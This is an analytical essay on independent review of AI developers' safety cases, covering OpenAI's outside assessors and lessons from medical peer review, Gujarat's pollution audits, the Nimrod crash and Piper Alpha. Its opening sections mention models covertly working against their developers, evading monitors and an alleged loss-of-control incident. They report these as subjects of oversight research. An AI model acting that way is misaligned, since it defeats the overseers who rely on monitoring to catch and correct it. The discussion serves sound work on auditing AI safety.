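- Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it.
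- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two have also tentatively agreed on a broader study of monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to assess alignment after the main stage of training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but it writes its assessments mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

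Apollo's engagement amounts to 24 person-months if the whole team works full-time, compared with less than one for the August investigation of the Hugging Face case. If the team started as soon as OpenAI signed, it would finish in March 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and devise its own experiments. It will have access to saved versions of the model from different points in training and to records from the run.

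Zvi Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good partners and their work valuable, but he thinks that none of this amounts to employee-level access and that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. He notes that the engagements are short and that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, Slack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is even roughly right, outsiders have examined only a small part of OpenAI's incident record.

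Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the outside teams and chooses which employees they may interview. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI says it developed the procedures with input from the assessors and that the procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

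Choosing the interviewees is the more worrying of these powers, because a reviewer learns most from employees who disagree with the official account, and those are the employees a company has most reason to leave out. A company could also have innocent reasons for choosing who is interviewed, such as sparing people who are busy with a launch. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

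Apollo has also agreed not to publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads a certain type of alert from the monitoring system. If Apollo finds records that prove it, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If it has only the engineer's word, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it may not report what the engineer said.

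A sensible argument for the rule is that one employee may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. The rule could also improve the quality of reassuring statements, such as the one about chain-of-thought training that Anthropic corrected after METR's questions in 2025. A company that has to sign such a statement will probably check it first.

The rule works badly for damaging statements. OpenAI can keep an uncomfortable remark out of a report by declining to confirm it, unless records prove the point. OpenAI also learns what somebody said when it receives a request for attestation, and since it chose the interviewees, it may be able to work out who said it. Few employees would take that risk lightly so soon after the October dismissals. Apollo has kept one useful protection, which is that OpenAI may not ask it to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

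All three dismissed researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz quotes Balesni recalling that, in the week Balesni left, outside reviewers were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access that the company had already publicly promised.

### Who reads the safety cases

OpenAI says that the new assessments will complement its safety cases, but it has promised "safety case documentation" to only one of the four assessors, Transluce. Transluce will receive the documents as background for judging OpenAI's tests. Its review could still reveal serious undercutting defeaters, such as a test that does not measure what the safety case assumes, but Transluce is not responsible for deciding whether the safety case's conclusion follows from the evidence. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public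 might never learn of a flaw in the argument for one of them.

Apollo comes closer to reviewing an argument, since it will assess four specific claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

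These could serve as the premises of a safety case, and Apollo will look for evidence against each one. But a complete review would also have to cover whether they are enough to support the case's conclusion. A model might have no incentive for subversion in training and still do great damage through an ordinary mistake. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case made a similar argument.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which would be an audit in the narrow sense. OpenAI's first phase therefore includes neither an audit nor a review of a whole safety case, although the assessors may uncover facts that matter to both. Anthropic's outside reviewers assess its arguments more directly, because METR and SecureBio both review sections of its risk reports.

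The assessments are also only loosely connected to decisions about models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then learn how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions, and an outsider could use that information to begin to judge whether a bad result ever stops a release.

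## Controlled trials of reviewers, dissenters and auditors

Nobody knows how many flaws the outside reviewers of AI safety cases missed, because there is no complete list of the flaws. Researchers who study medical journals avoid this problem by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers find. Other experiments have tested whether a critic needs to be sincere, whether auditors report more honestly when their clients no longer choose and pay them, and whether more inspections reduce violations. None of these experiments involved AI, and their conditions often differed greatly from those of a few experts reviewing a new technology.

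### Planted errors

*Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee et al., 1998) tested whether anonymity affected how carefully reviewers read. The researchers took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change helped reviewers find more of the weaknesses. Those who replied commented on about two of the eight on average.

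Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with similar results. They altered reports of three medical experiments and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They also removed anything that could identify the original authors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that 418 to 522 people reviewed each paper and found, on average, 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors (29% to 33%).

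Reviewers also do poorly with natural errors, which could be easier to spot than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. Many of those deficiencies were probably less serious than Schroter's planted errors, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

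Training helped very little. Some of Schroter's reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a teaching package after the first paper, but this only slightly affected how many errors they found. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied a lot between trials and the confidence interval was wide, so a modest benefit remains possible.

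Experience does not reliably predict review quality either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Previous reviews are probably a better guide than CVs for choosing safety case reviewers.

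A 30% detection rate is a bigger problem for a safety case than for a journal. An editor can reject a paper over one fatal error, and a reviewer with a 29% chance of finding each of nine errors has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, if the chances are independent. But if a developer fixes the three errors its reviewer found and then releases the model, six errors remain. In the earlier example, in which 10% of safety cases were flawed, a 30% detection rate would reduce that share only to 7%, even if the developer acted on every finding.

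Reviewers of AI safety cases should do better than journal reviewers in some respects. In the *BMJ* trial that measured reviewing time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, while the team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months. METR could also question Anthropic's staff, whereas journal reviewers normally can't question authors. But medical researchers have settled rules for running a trial, so a trained reader knows that allocating patients in a biased way is an error. AI reviewers have few such rules, and the team that examined DeepMind's case had to supply its own definition of severe harm.

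The 30% figure therefore can't simply be applied to AI. The trials are still a good reason not to infer from a short list of findings that a safety case has few flaws. A developer could measure the rate directly by planting flaws in an old safety case and giving it to reviewers who haven't seen the original.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Comparing the flaws that two reviewers find separately can give a rough estimate of how many they both missed, even when nobody has planted the flaws. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) contains counts from real safety cases that can be used to make this estimate, but does not include the estimate itself.

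Two of the paper's authors independently read arguments from three safety cases and marked faulty reasoning. One case was for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary argument about the safety of European airspace as a whole. The first case, for example, included four reasons for believing that the design of the pilots' training was valid. Three of them were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which is no evidence that the design was good.

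| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewers agreed surprisingly little. In the aircraft separation case, each complained twice about ambiguous language, but about different passages. They agreed more on the most important flaw in the airspace case, that the argument covered each region separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

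The estimate works in the same way as a biologist's count of fish in a lake, in which the biologist marks one catch and sees how many marked fish turn up in the next. In the airspace case, reviewer B found 4 of the 10 flaws that reviewer A had found, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. If B found 40% of all the flaws, B's 8 findings imply a total of 20:

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

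Together the two reviewers found 14, so they probably missed about 6.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the reviewers find flaws independently of each other. If they share blind spots, these assumptions fail and the estimate is too low. Suppose the airspace argument contained 20 more flaws that neither reviewer could see, because both accepted the same mistaken premise. One reviewer would still have found 10 flaws and the other 8, with 4 in common, so the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 40, and they would have missed 26 flaws instead of 6.

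A milder version of the problem arises whenever some flaws are more obvious than others. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 obvious flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 10 subtle ones. On average, two reviewers would find 9 flaws each, with 6.5 in common, so the formula would estimate a total of about 12.5. Since they would have found 11.5 between them, they would conclude that they had missed about one flaw, when they had missed about 8.5.

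The estimate can also be too high. For the aircraft separation case, the formula gives a total of about 68 flaws, but reviewer A had deliberately stopped marking one bad inference after its first few appearances, while reviewer B marked it every time. Treating that inference as a single flaw leaves 12 findings for A, 4 for B and 1 in common, which gives an estimate of 48. One more match would have halved the estimate to 24. Mistaken objections also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers seldom make the same mistake. In the waste store case, the reviewers later agreed that one of A's three objections was wrong. The formula gives no estimate for that case because B found nothing.

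Frontier AI is a small field whose reviewers often know each other's work, so shared blind spots are probably the bigger concern. It would be sensible to treat an overlap estimate as closer to a minimum and to include a reviewer from a different background, such as aviation safety. The estimate also requires reviewers to examine the same material before they compare notes. The two people who searched Google DeepMind's argument for defeaters each took a different branch, which saved time but left no overlap to measure.

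Greenwell and colleagues had only two reviewers, who already suspected that such fallacies were common and had no expert knowledge of aviation or nuclear waste. The reviewers examined the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Their counts are therefore weak evidence about how often safety cases are flawed, but they show that two careful people can find very different fallacies in the same nine pages.

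### Assigned and sincere critics

Mill ranked sincere critics above assigned devil's advocates. Charlan Nemeth, an American psychologist, and her colleagues compared the two kinds of critic in experiments.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low payment. In some groups a third person, B, agreed, and in others B argued for a high payment. Some participants who heard B disagree believed B was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both versions.

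Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had written. People who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for their original view, whereas sincere dissent encouraged people to consider other possibilities.

The presentation was identical, so the difference must have come from the listeners, who took the same words less seriously, or more defensively, when they knew that someone was playing a role. Mill's worry that an insincere critic would present an argument badly cannot explain the result.

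Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. They also tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if the others knew what the advocate really thought. The advocate was known to agree with the assigned position in one version and to disagree with it in another, and in a third the advocate's opinion was unknown. Sincere dissent gave better results than all three. Even an advocate who held the assigned view did worse, so being assigned the role seems to weaken a critic's influence. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

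These experiments are limited evidence about safety reviews because they did not measure whether the critic found a real error or whether the final decision was correct, and someone can have many original thoughts and still be wrong. The participants also had no product to launch or reputation to protect, either of which could make a person resist even a sincere critic.

An assigned critic may still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared devil's advocacy with "dialectic inquiry", in which people argue for competing plans based on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to plan. Undercutting defeaters often concern assumptions, so the result is useful to anyone organizing a review, though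 the study does not compare assigned critics with sincere ones.

For AI safety cases, Nemeth's findings are more relevant to how developers respond to objections than to how many flaws reviewers find. Anthropic could check METR's objection about the unanswered survey question against its own records, so METR's motives were irrelevant. A reviewer's sincerity may matter more when the objection concerns a judgement that nobody can easily check, such as whether human overseers would notice a subtle act of sabotage. A developer may find it easy to dismiss such an objection if it thinks the reviewer raised it only because the job required one.

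Professional reviewers fall somewhere between assigned and sincere critics. The team that examined Google DeepMind's case had the assigned role of attacking it, but presumably believed the objections it published. Recruiting at least one person who already doubted a safety case would bring a review closer to Nemeth's sincere condition, but the developer could more easily portray that person as hostile.

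### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A reviewer may also find a problem and decide not to report it. The best experimental evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law has required the more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factories chose and paid their own auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system had largely broken down. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but the required measurements cost a typical textile factory's auditor about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently saving money by skipping some of the readings. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but when independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings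 were above it. Auditors placed most of their reported readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The system already barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed a false report. These safeguards did little good while factories could reward a lenient auditor with more work and the regulator hardly ever checked the readings.

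The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the existing one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
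- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

In the existing system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as meeting the legal limit. The reform lowered this by 23 percentage points, a fall of about 80%. Auditors concealed roughly two thirds of violations in the existing system and about one in seven in the reformed one. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

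About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less certain than the fall in false reports, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were probably genuine, because the same factories had a record of violations.

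Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the dirtiest factories a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave the others.

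The trial cannot isolate the effect of each part of the reform, because every factory in the reformed group received the whole package. Separating the parts would have required several groups, such as one with randomly assigned auditors but no repeated measurements, and the sample was too small for that. Some parts might also work only in combination. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with a fixed fee. If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor could collect the fee without doing the work, or take a bribe.

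When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. However, the researchers did not randomize when the bonus began, so something else that happened at the same time could have contributed.

Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the study, reports in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that a revised scheme dated January 2015 included random assignment, fixed fees and expert rechecks. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the effect could fade if, for example, the engineers who repeat the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

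The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence that it matters who selects and pays the reviewer, and AI developers still choose most of their own. But the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. The 80% fall was possible because auditors had been inventing readings on a large scale, and there is no comparable evidence against the reviewers of AI safety cases. Changing who pays also wouldn't help an honest reviewer understand how a model could evade monitoring.

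Some parts of the reform would be easier for AI reviewers to adopt than others. A central fund would be fairly simple, but random assignment would be harder. It worked in Gujarat because dozens of firms could do much the same job, whereas OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities and are not interchangeable. An independent body could choose among the qualified reviewers instead, although the trial did not test this. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit reviewers who have to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models.

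Repeating a safety case reviewer's work would be harder. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days after the first measurement and compare the results. A second review team could repeat some of the tests or check a sample of the factual claims, but if the two teams disagree about whether an argument is convincing, no measurement can show which is right. For the same reason, a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate, and it might encourage reviewers to concentrate on trivial points that are easy to verify.

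### More inspections, same penalties

During the same period, the researchers also tested whether factories would pollute less if the regulator inspected them more often. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of social policies, each factory in the test group was due at least one inspection a year, with a 66% chance of another in each of the other three quarters. The regulator could not choose which factories in the group received the extra visits. The number of inspections more than doubled, but the penalties for violations stayed the same.

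According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, factories that would have been just above the legal limit moved to just below it, but pollution fell only slightly overall.

The experiment does not cleanly test whether finding more violations achieves little without harsher penalties, because it changed how the regulator selected factories as well as how often it visited them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In the paper's model, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The random visits found fewer of the extreme violators whom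 the regulator was willing to punish severely.

The two explanations are compatible. Suppose a regulator finds ten extreme violations and acts on seven of them. Extra inspections then turn up ten minor violations, and it acts on one. The number of findings doubles, but the number it acts on rises only from seven to eight.

If a safety review produces a long list of small defects, a developer might likewise correct all the wording and leave its decision about the model unchanged. The comparison with factories is limited, though, because they faced a numerical limit and a regulator that could cut off their electricity, as it had done to about one in ten of the sampled factories in the year before the audit trial. AI developers have more reason than most factories to care about embarrassment, but no experiment has tested whether embarrassment is enough to make them delay a profitable release.

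The findings on targeting are easier to apply. A few reviewers with limited time should be free to follow their suspicions, and they need enough inside information to form well-founded ones. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's regulator chose its targets fairly well despite having poor information about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Random selection is more useful for checking the reviewers. In the audit trial, repeated readings kept auditors honest partly because they couldn't predict which readings the engineers would repeat.

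## Safety case review for Nimrod aircraft and North Sea platforms

Britain's long experience of reviewing safety cases in military aviation and offshore oil can add to the evidence from trials. The reviewers of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case could have rejected it, but they approved it without reading it properly. In the North Sea, a company may not operate an oil platform until a government regulator has accepted its safety case.

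### The loss of XV230

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, less than 90 seconds after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started without enemy action, when fuel that had leaked or overflowed into a compartment in the lower fuselage touched a pipe carrying very hot air.

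The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why nobody had noticed the danger. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to design decisions made over two decades. Engineers fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and the Nimrod's was written between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws, and he concluded that careful work on it would have prevented the accident.

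BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined," according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so investigators had to work from photographs and recording equipment. But the doubt is mainly about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow during refuelling the most likely source and a leaking pipe joint the second most likely. In both explanations the hot pipe ignited the fuel, so a proper assessment of that pipe would have been useful.

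### How three organizations approved the case

BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the safety case. Its customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group in the Ministry of Defence that managed the aircraft, which also carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's account of what they did runs as follows:

1. BAE Systems listed the hazards but left 40% of them "open", meaning that they still needed work, and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, Hazard H73, was in both groups.
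2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.
3. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision. It did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully or check the work in any other way.
4. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting, who asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without having read any of the reports.
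5. The project team signed off BAE Systems' work too. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the approval took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. Work on the safety case continued into 2005, so there was still time to act on it.

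The case also contained factual errors, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* uses as a warning to later authors. The case claimed that the compartment had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. It stated that the hot pipe was in use only during engine start, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel joint at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was having about one such leak a fortnight.

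People with no expertise in safety arguments could have found these mistakes. A mechanic could have pointed out that there was no fire suppression system, and a crew member could have explained when the pipe was hot. But none of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped write the case, and very few knew it existed. The complete version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

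### What failed in the Nimrod review

A review can fail because the reviewers lack independence, do not pay attention, cannot see the evidence, or have no power to act on what they find. In the Nimrod case, the clearest failure was inattention. QinetiQ did not read the reports, and the project team did not read them carefully. Either could have discovered that much of the work was unfinished, because BAE Systems had marked the hazards as open in the reports. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, describes a similar problem, in which an author claims that all hazards are under control and cites a list of hazards as proof. A reviewer has to read the list to check that claim.

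The Nimrod review was less independent than it looked. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, but it never clarified its role, and Haddon-Cave criticized the project team for failing to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. All three organizations also assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so QinetiQ was liable to miss the same problems as BAE Systems.

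Access was poor because BAE Systems concealed the scale of the problem at the meetings and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had almost no chance to comment. This does not excuse the project team and QinetiQ, who could have read the reports. Lack of power was the smallest problem, since the project team, as the customer, could have refused to accept the work and QinetiQ could have refused to sign.

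Hazard H73 blurs the distinction between detecting a flaw and responding to it. BAE Systems had partly detected the danger, since it listed the hazard, but nobody followed it up properly. The strict rules of Assurance 2.0, under which an unresolved doubt suspends the conclusion, would have helped by requiring the project team to close H73 or justify accepting the risk. But the team could still have given the same bad justification that it gave for calling the risk tolerable.

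The failed review may also have been worse than no review. Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. The Military Aviation Authority makes the same point about the imaginary fire suppression system, since believing in it could have discouraged people from thinking further about the hazard.

### Haddon-Cave's remedies

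Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator, rather than outside consultants, to write and maintain safety cases, with a major role for crews and mechanics. He wanted the documents to be short and easy to understand, and to be renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. But he thought the people who set safety policy, audited it and enforced it should be thoroughly independent. He objected to outsiders writing the argument, because that let the operator avoid thinking about it, but not to outsiders criticizing it. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a talk at a conference for the 25th anniversary of the Piper Alpha disaster, Haddon-Cave (2013) praised the "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room who spoils a comfortable consensus.

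According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* records that BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failures in applying its own procedures and apologized unreservedly.

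This was a high response rate for an inquiry with few formal powers. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, points out that the inquiry had no statutory authority, worked on the ministry's premises and borrowed some of its staff, yet its findings leave no doubt that it was independent. That mildly encourages reviewers who work inside AI companies. However, Haddon-Cave wrote after 14 deaths, for a government that had asked for his report and published it in full, and a reviewer who finds a hazard before anyone has died cannot count on the same reception.

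### Piper Alpha and the power to refuse

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, workers on the evening shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire, but Cullen judged the inspections too superficial to be a useful test of how the operator managed safety. The inspector worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for encouraging oil production. Cullen recommended giving responsibility for inspections to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of safety at work,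 and the government made the change in 1991.

Cullen also recommended that every operator write a safety case. The case was to be how the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", as the Military Aviation Authority quotes him. He wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put his proposal into law. Companies had until November 1993 to submit cases for their existing platforms, and from November 1995 they could not operate them without cases that the HSE had accepted.

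The HSE accepts a safety case when it is satisfied that the operator's approach can achieve the necessary level of safety if carried out as described. Acceptance does not certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible. Cullen thought that the people a failure would directly affect should organize safety themselves. If acceptance were a guarantee, they could leave that to the regulator.

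Once a safety case is accepted, the operator also commits an offence if it does not follow the procedures described in it. This gives companies a reason not to make claims like the one about the Nimrod's fire suppression system, because an inspector can go to the platform and look for the equipment.

If the HSE refuses to accept the case for a new platform, the operator cannot start production. If it refuses a major revision to an existing case, the operator cannot make the change and must keep to the version accepted earlier. The operator can correct the faults and resubmit the case. A 2005 version of the regulations also let operators appeal to a government minister. Formal refusals are a poor measure of the HSE's influence, because its specialists normally raise objections first and the operator revises the case in response.

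This review is binding, so an operator that disagrees with a serious objection can try to persuade the HSE or appeal, but it can't just publish a reply and carry on. The response rate should therefore be close to 100% for objections that the regulator considers serious enough to justify refusal. The operator pays for the HSE's time but can't hire a more lenient regulator, which also avoids the main weakness of the old audits in Gujarat.

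The British nuclear industry works in a similar way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* states that nobody may operate certain nuclear installations without a licence, and that a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case.

However, a regulator with power over the operator is not necessarily attentive. Cullen later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, which killed 31 people. British railways already had a system of accepted safety cases. But as Haddon-Cave recounts, witnesses told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. One witness, a former railway inspector, suggested that auditors may have believed they only had to check whether a company complied with its accepted case. They seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

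Once a regulator has accepted a safety case, later inspectors may use it as the standard for judging the company and stop looking for flaws in it. Offshore operators originally had to resubmit their cases every three years, and since 2005 they have had to review them thoroughly at least every five years. That may be often enough for a steel platform, but a frontier AI developer can replace its most capable model several times a year. METR took nine weeks to review one section of an Anthropic report, so a regulator with the HSE's powers would need to work much faster or make developers wait.

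### Did the offshore regime reduce accidents?

No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since 1988, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. If the old regime would have produced one every 50 years on average, there would still have been about a 46% chance of none in the next 38 years. By the Kemeny and Oppenheim formula, this record has a weight of only about 0.37, out of a maximum of 1, as evidence that the reforms removed the danger entirely rather than changed nothing.

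Hydrocarbon releases, which are escapes of oil or gas, provide more data. Most do not ignite, but a large one can start the kind of fire that destroyed Piper Alpha. The HSE has kept a database of them since 1992, also on Cullen's recommendation. The number of serious releases fell considerably, though unevenly, between the late 1990s and the 2010s. The HSE recorded 61 major and significant releases in the year to March 2009 and 85 the following year, an increase of 39% with no change in the rule on acceptance.

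The long decline is consistent with the regime having worked, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from review:

- Every platform came under the new rules on the same timetable, so there is no comparison group.
- The database began in the year of the regulations, so it has no reliable figures from before them.
- Other reforms came in at around the same time. They included the change of regulator, new rules on emergency valves and, later, independent checks of safety-critical equipment.
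- The industry changed too. Platforms aged, production fell after 1999, and the HSE and the operators ran campaigns aimed specifically at leaks. Changes in the reporting rules also affected how many releases companies reported.

Even a perfect comparison of leak statistics from platforms with and without the regime would not separate the effect of writing a safety case from the effect of the regulator's review. An operator may find a dangerous valve while writing its case, before the regulator reads it. Cullen hoped for this when he described the case as a demonstration by the operator to itself. Writing the case may reduce the share of cases that are flawed before review, and the regulator may then remove some of the remaining flaws. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the drafts that operators submitted, the objections the HSE raised and the changes that followed.

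### Leveson's criticism and the reply

Nancy Leveson doubts that safety cases are the right thing to ask for. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have them look for ways the system could cause an accident, which is the approach the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case took. She also complains that people promote safety cases with very little evidence that they work better than the alternatives, and the offshore figures do not provide that evidence.

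The Nimrod case seems to support her. Haddon-Cave called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. Yet he blamed the way people had used the method and wanted to keep it, telling nuclear engineers in 2017 that, properly used, safety cases were "invaluable".

Other defenders suggest changing what the author of a safety case has to argue. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, whose views Haddon-Cave shared, said that because no system is absolutely safe, the author should argue that the risks are under control and identify where more work is needed. An author who has to list what is still wrong has less opportunity to ignore it. Kelly also thinks that a safety case regime needs skill in both building arguments and attacking them, and that people often neglect the second. On his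 view, a biased author is tolerable if a capable critic reads the case, because a weak case will then have to change.

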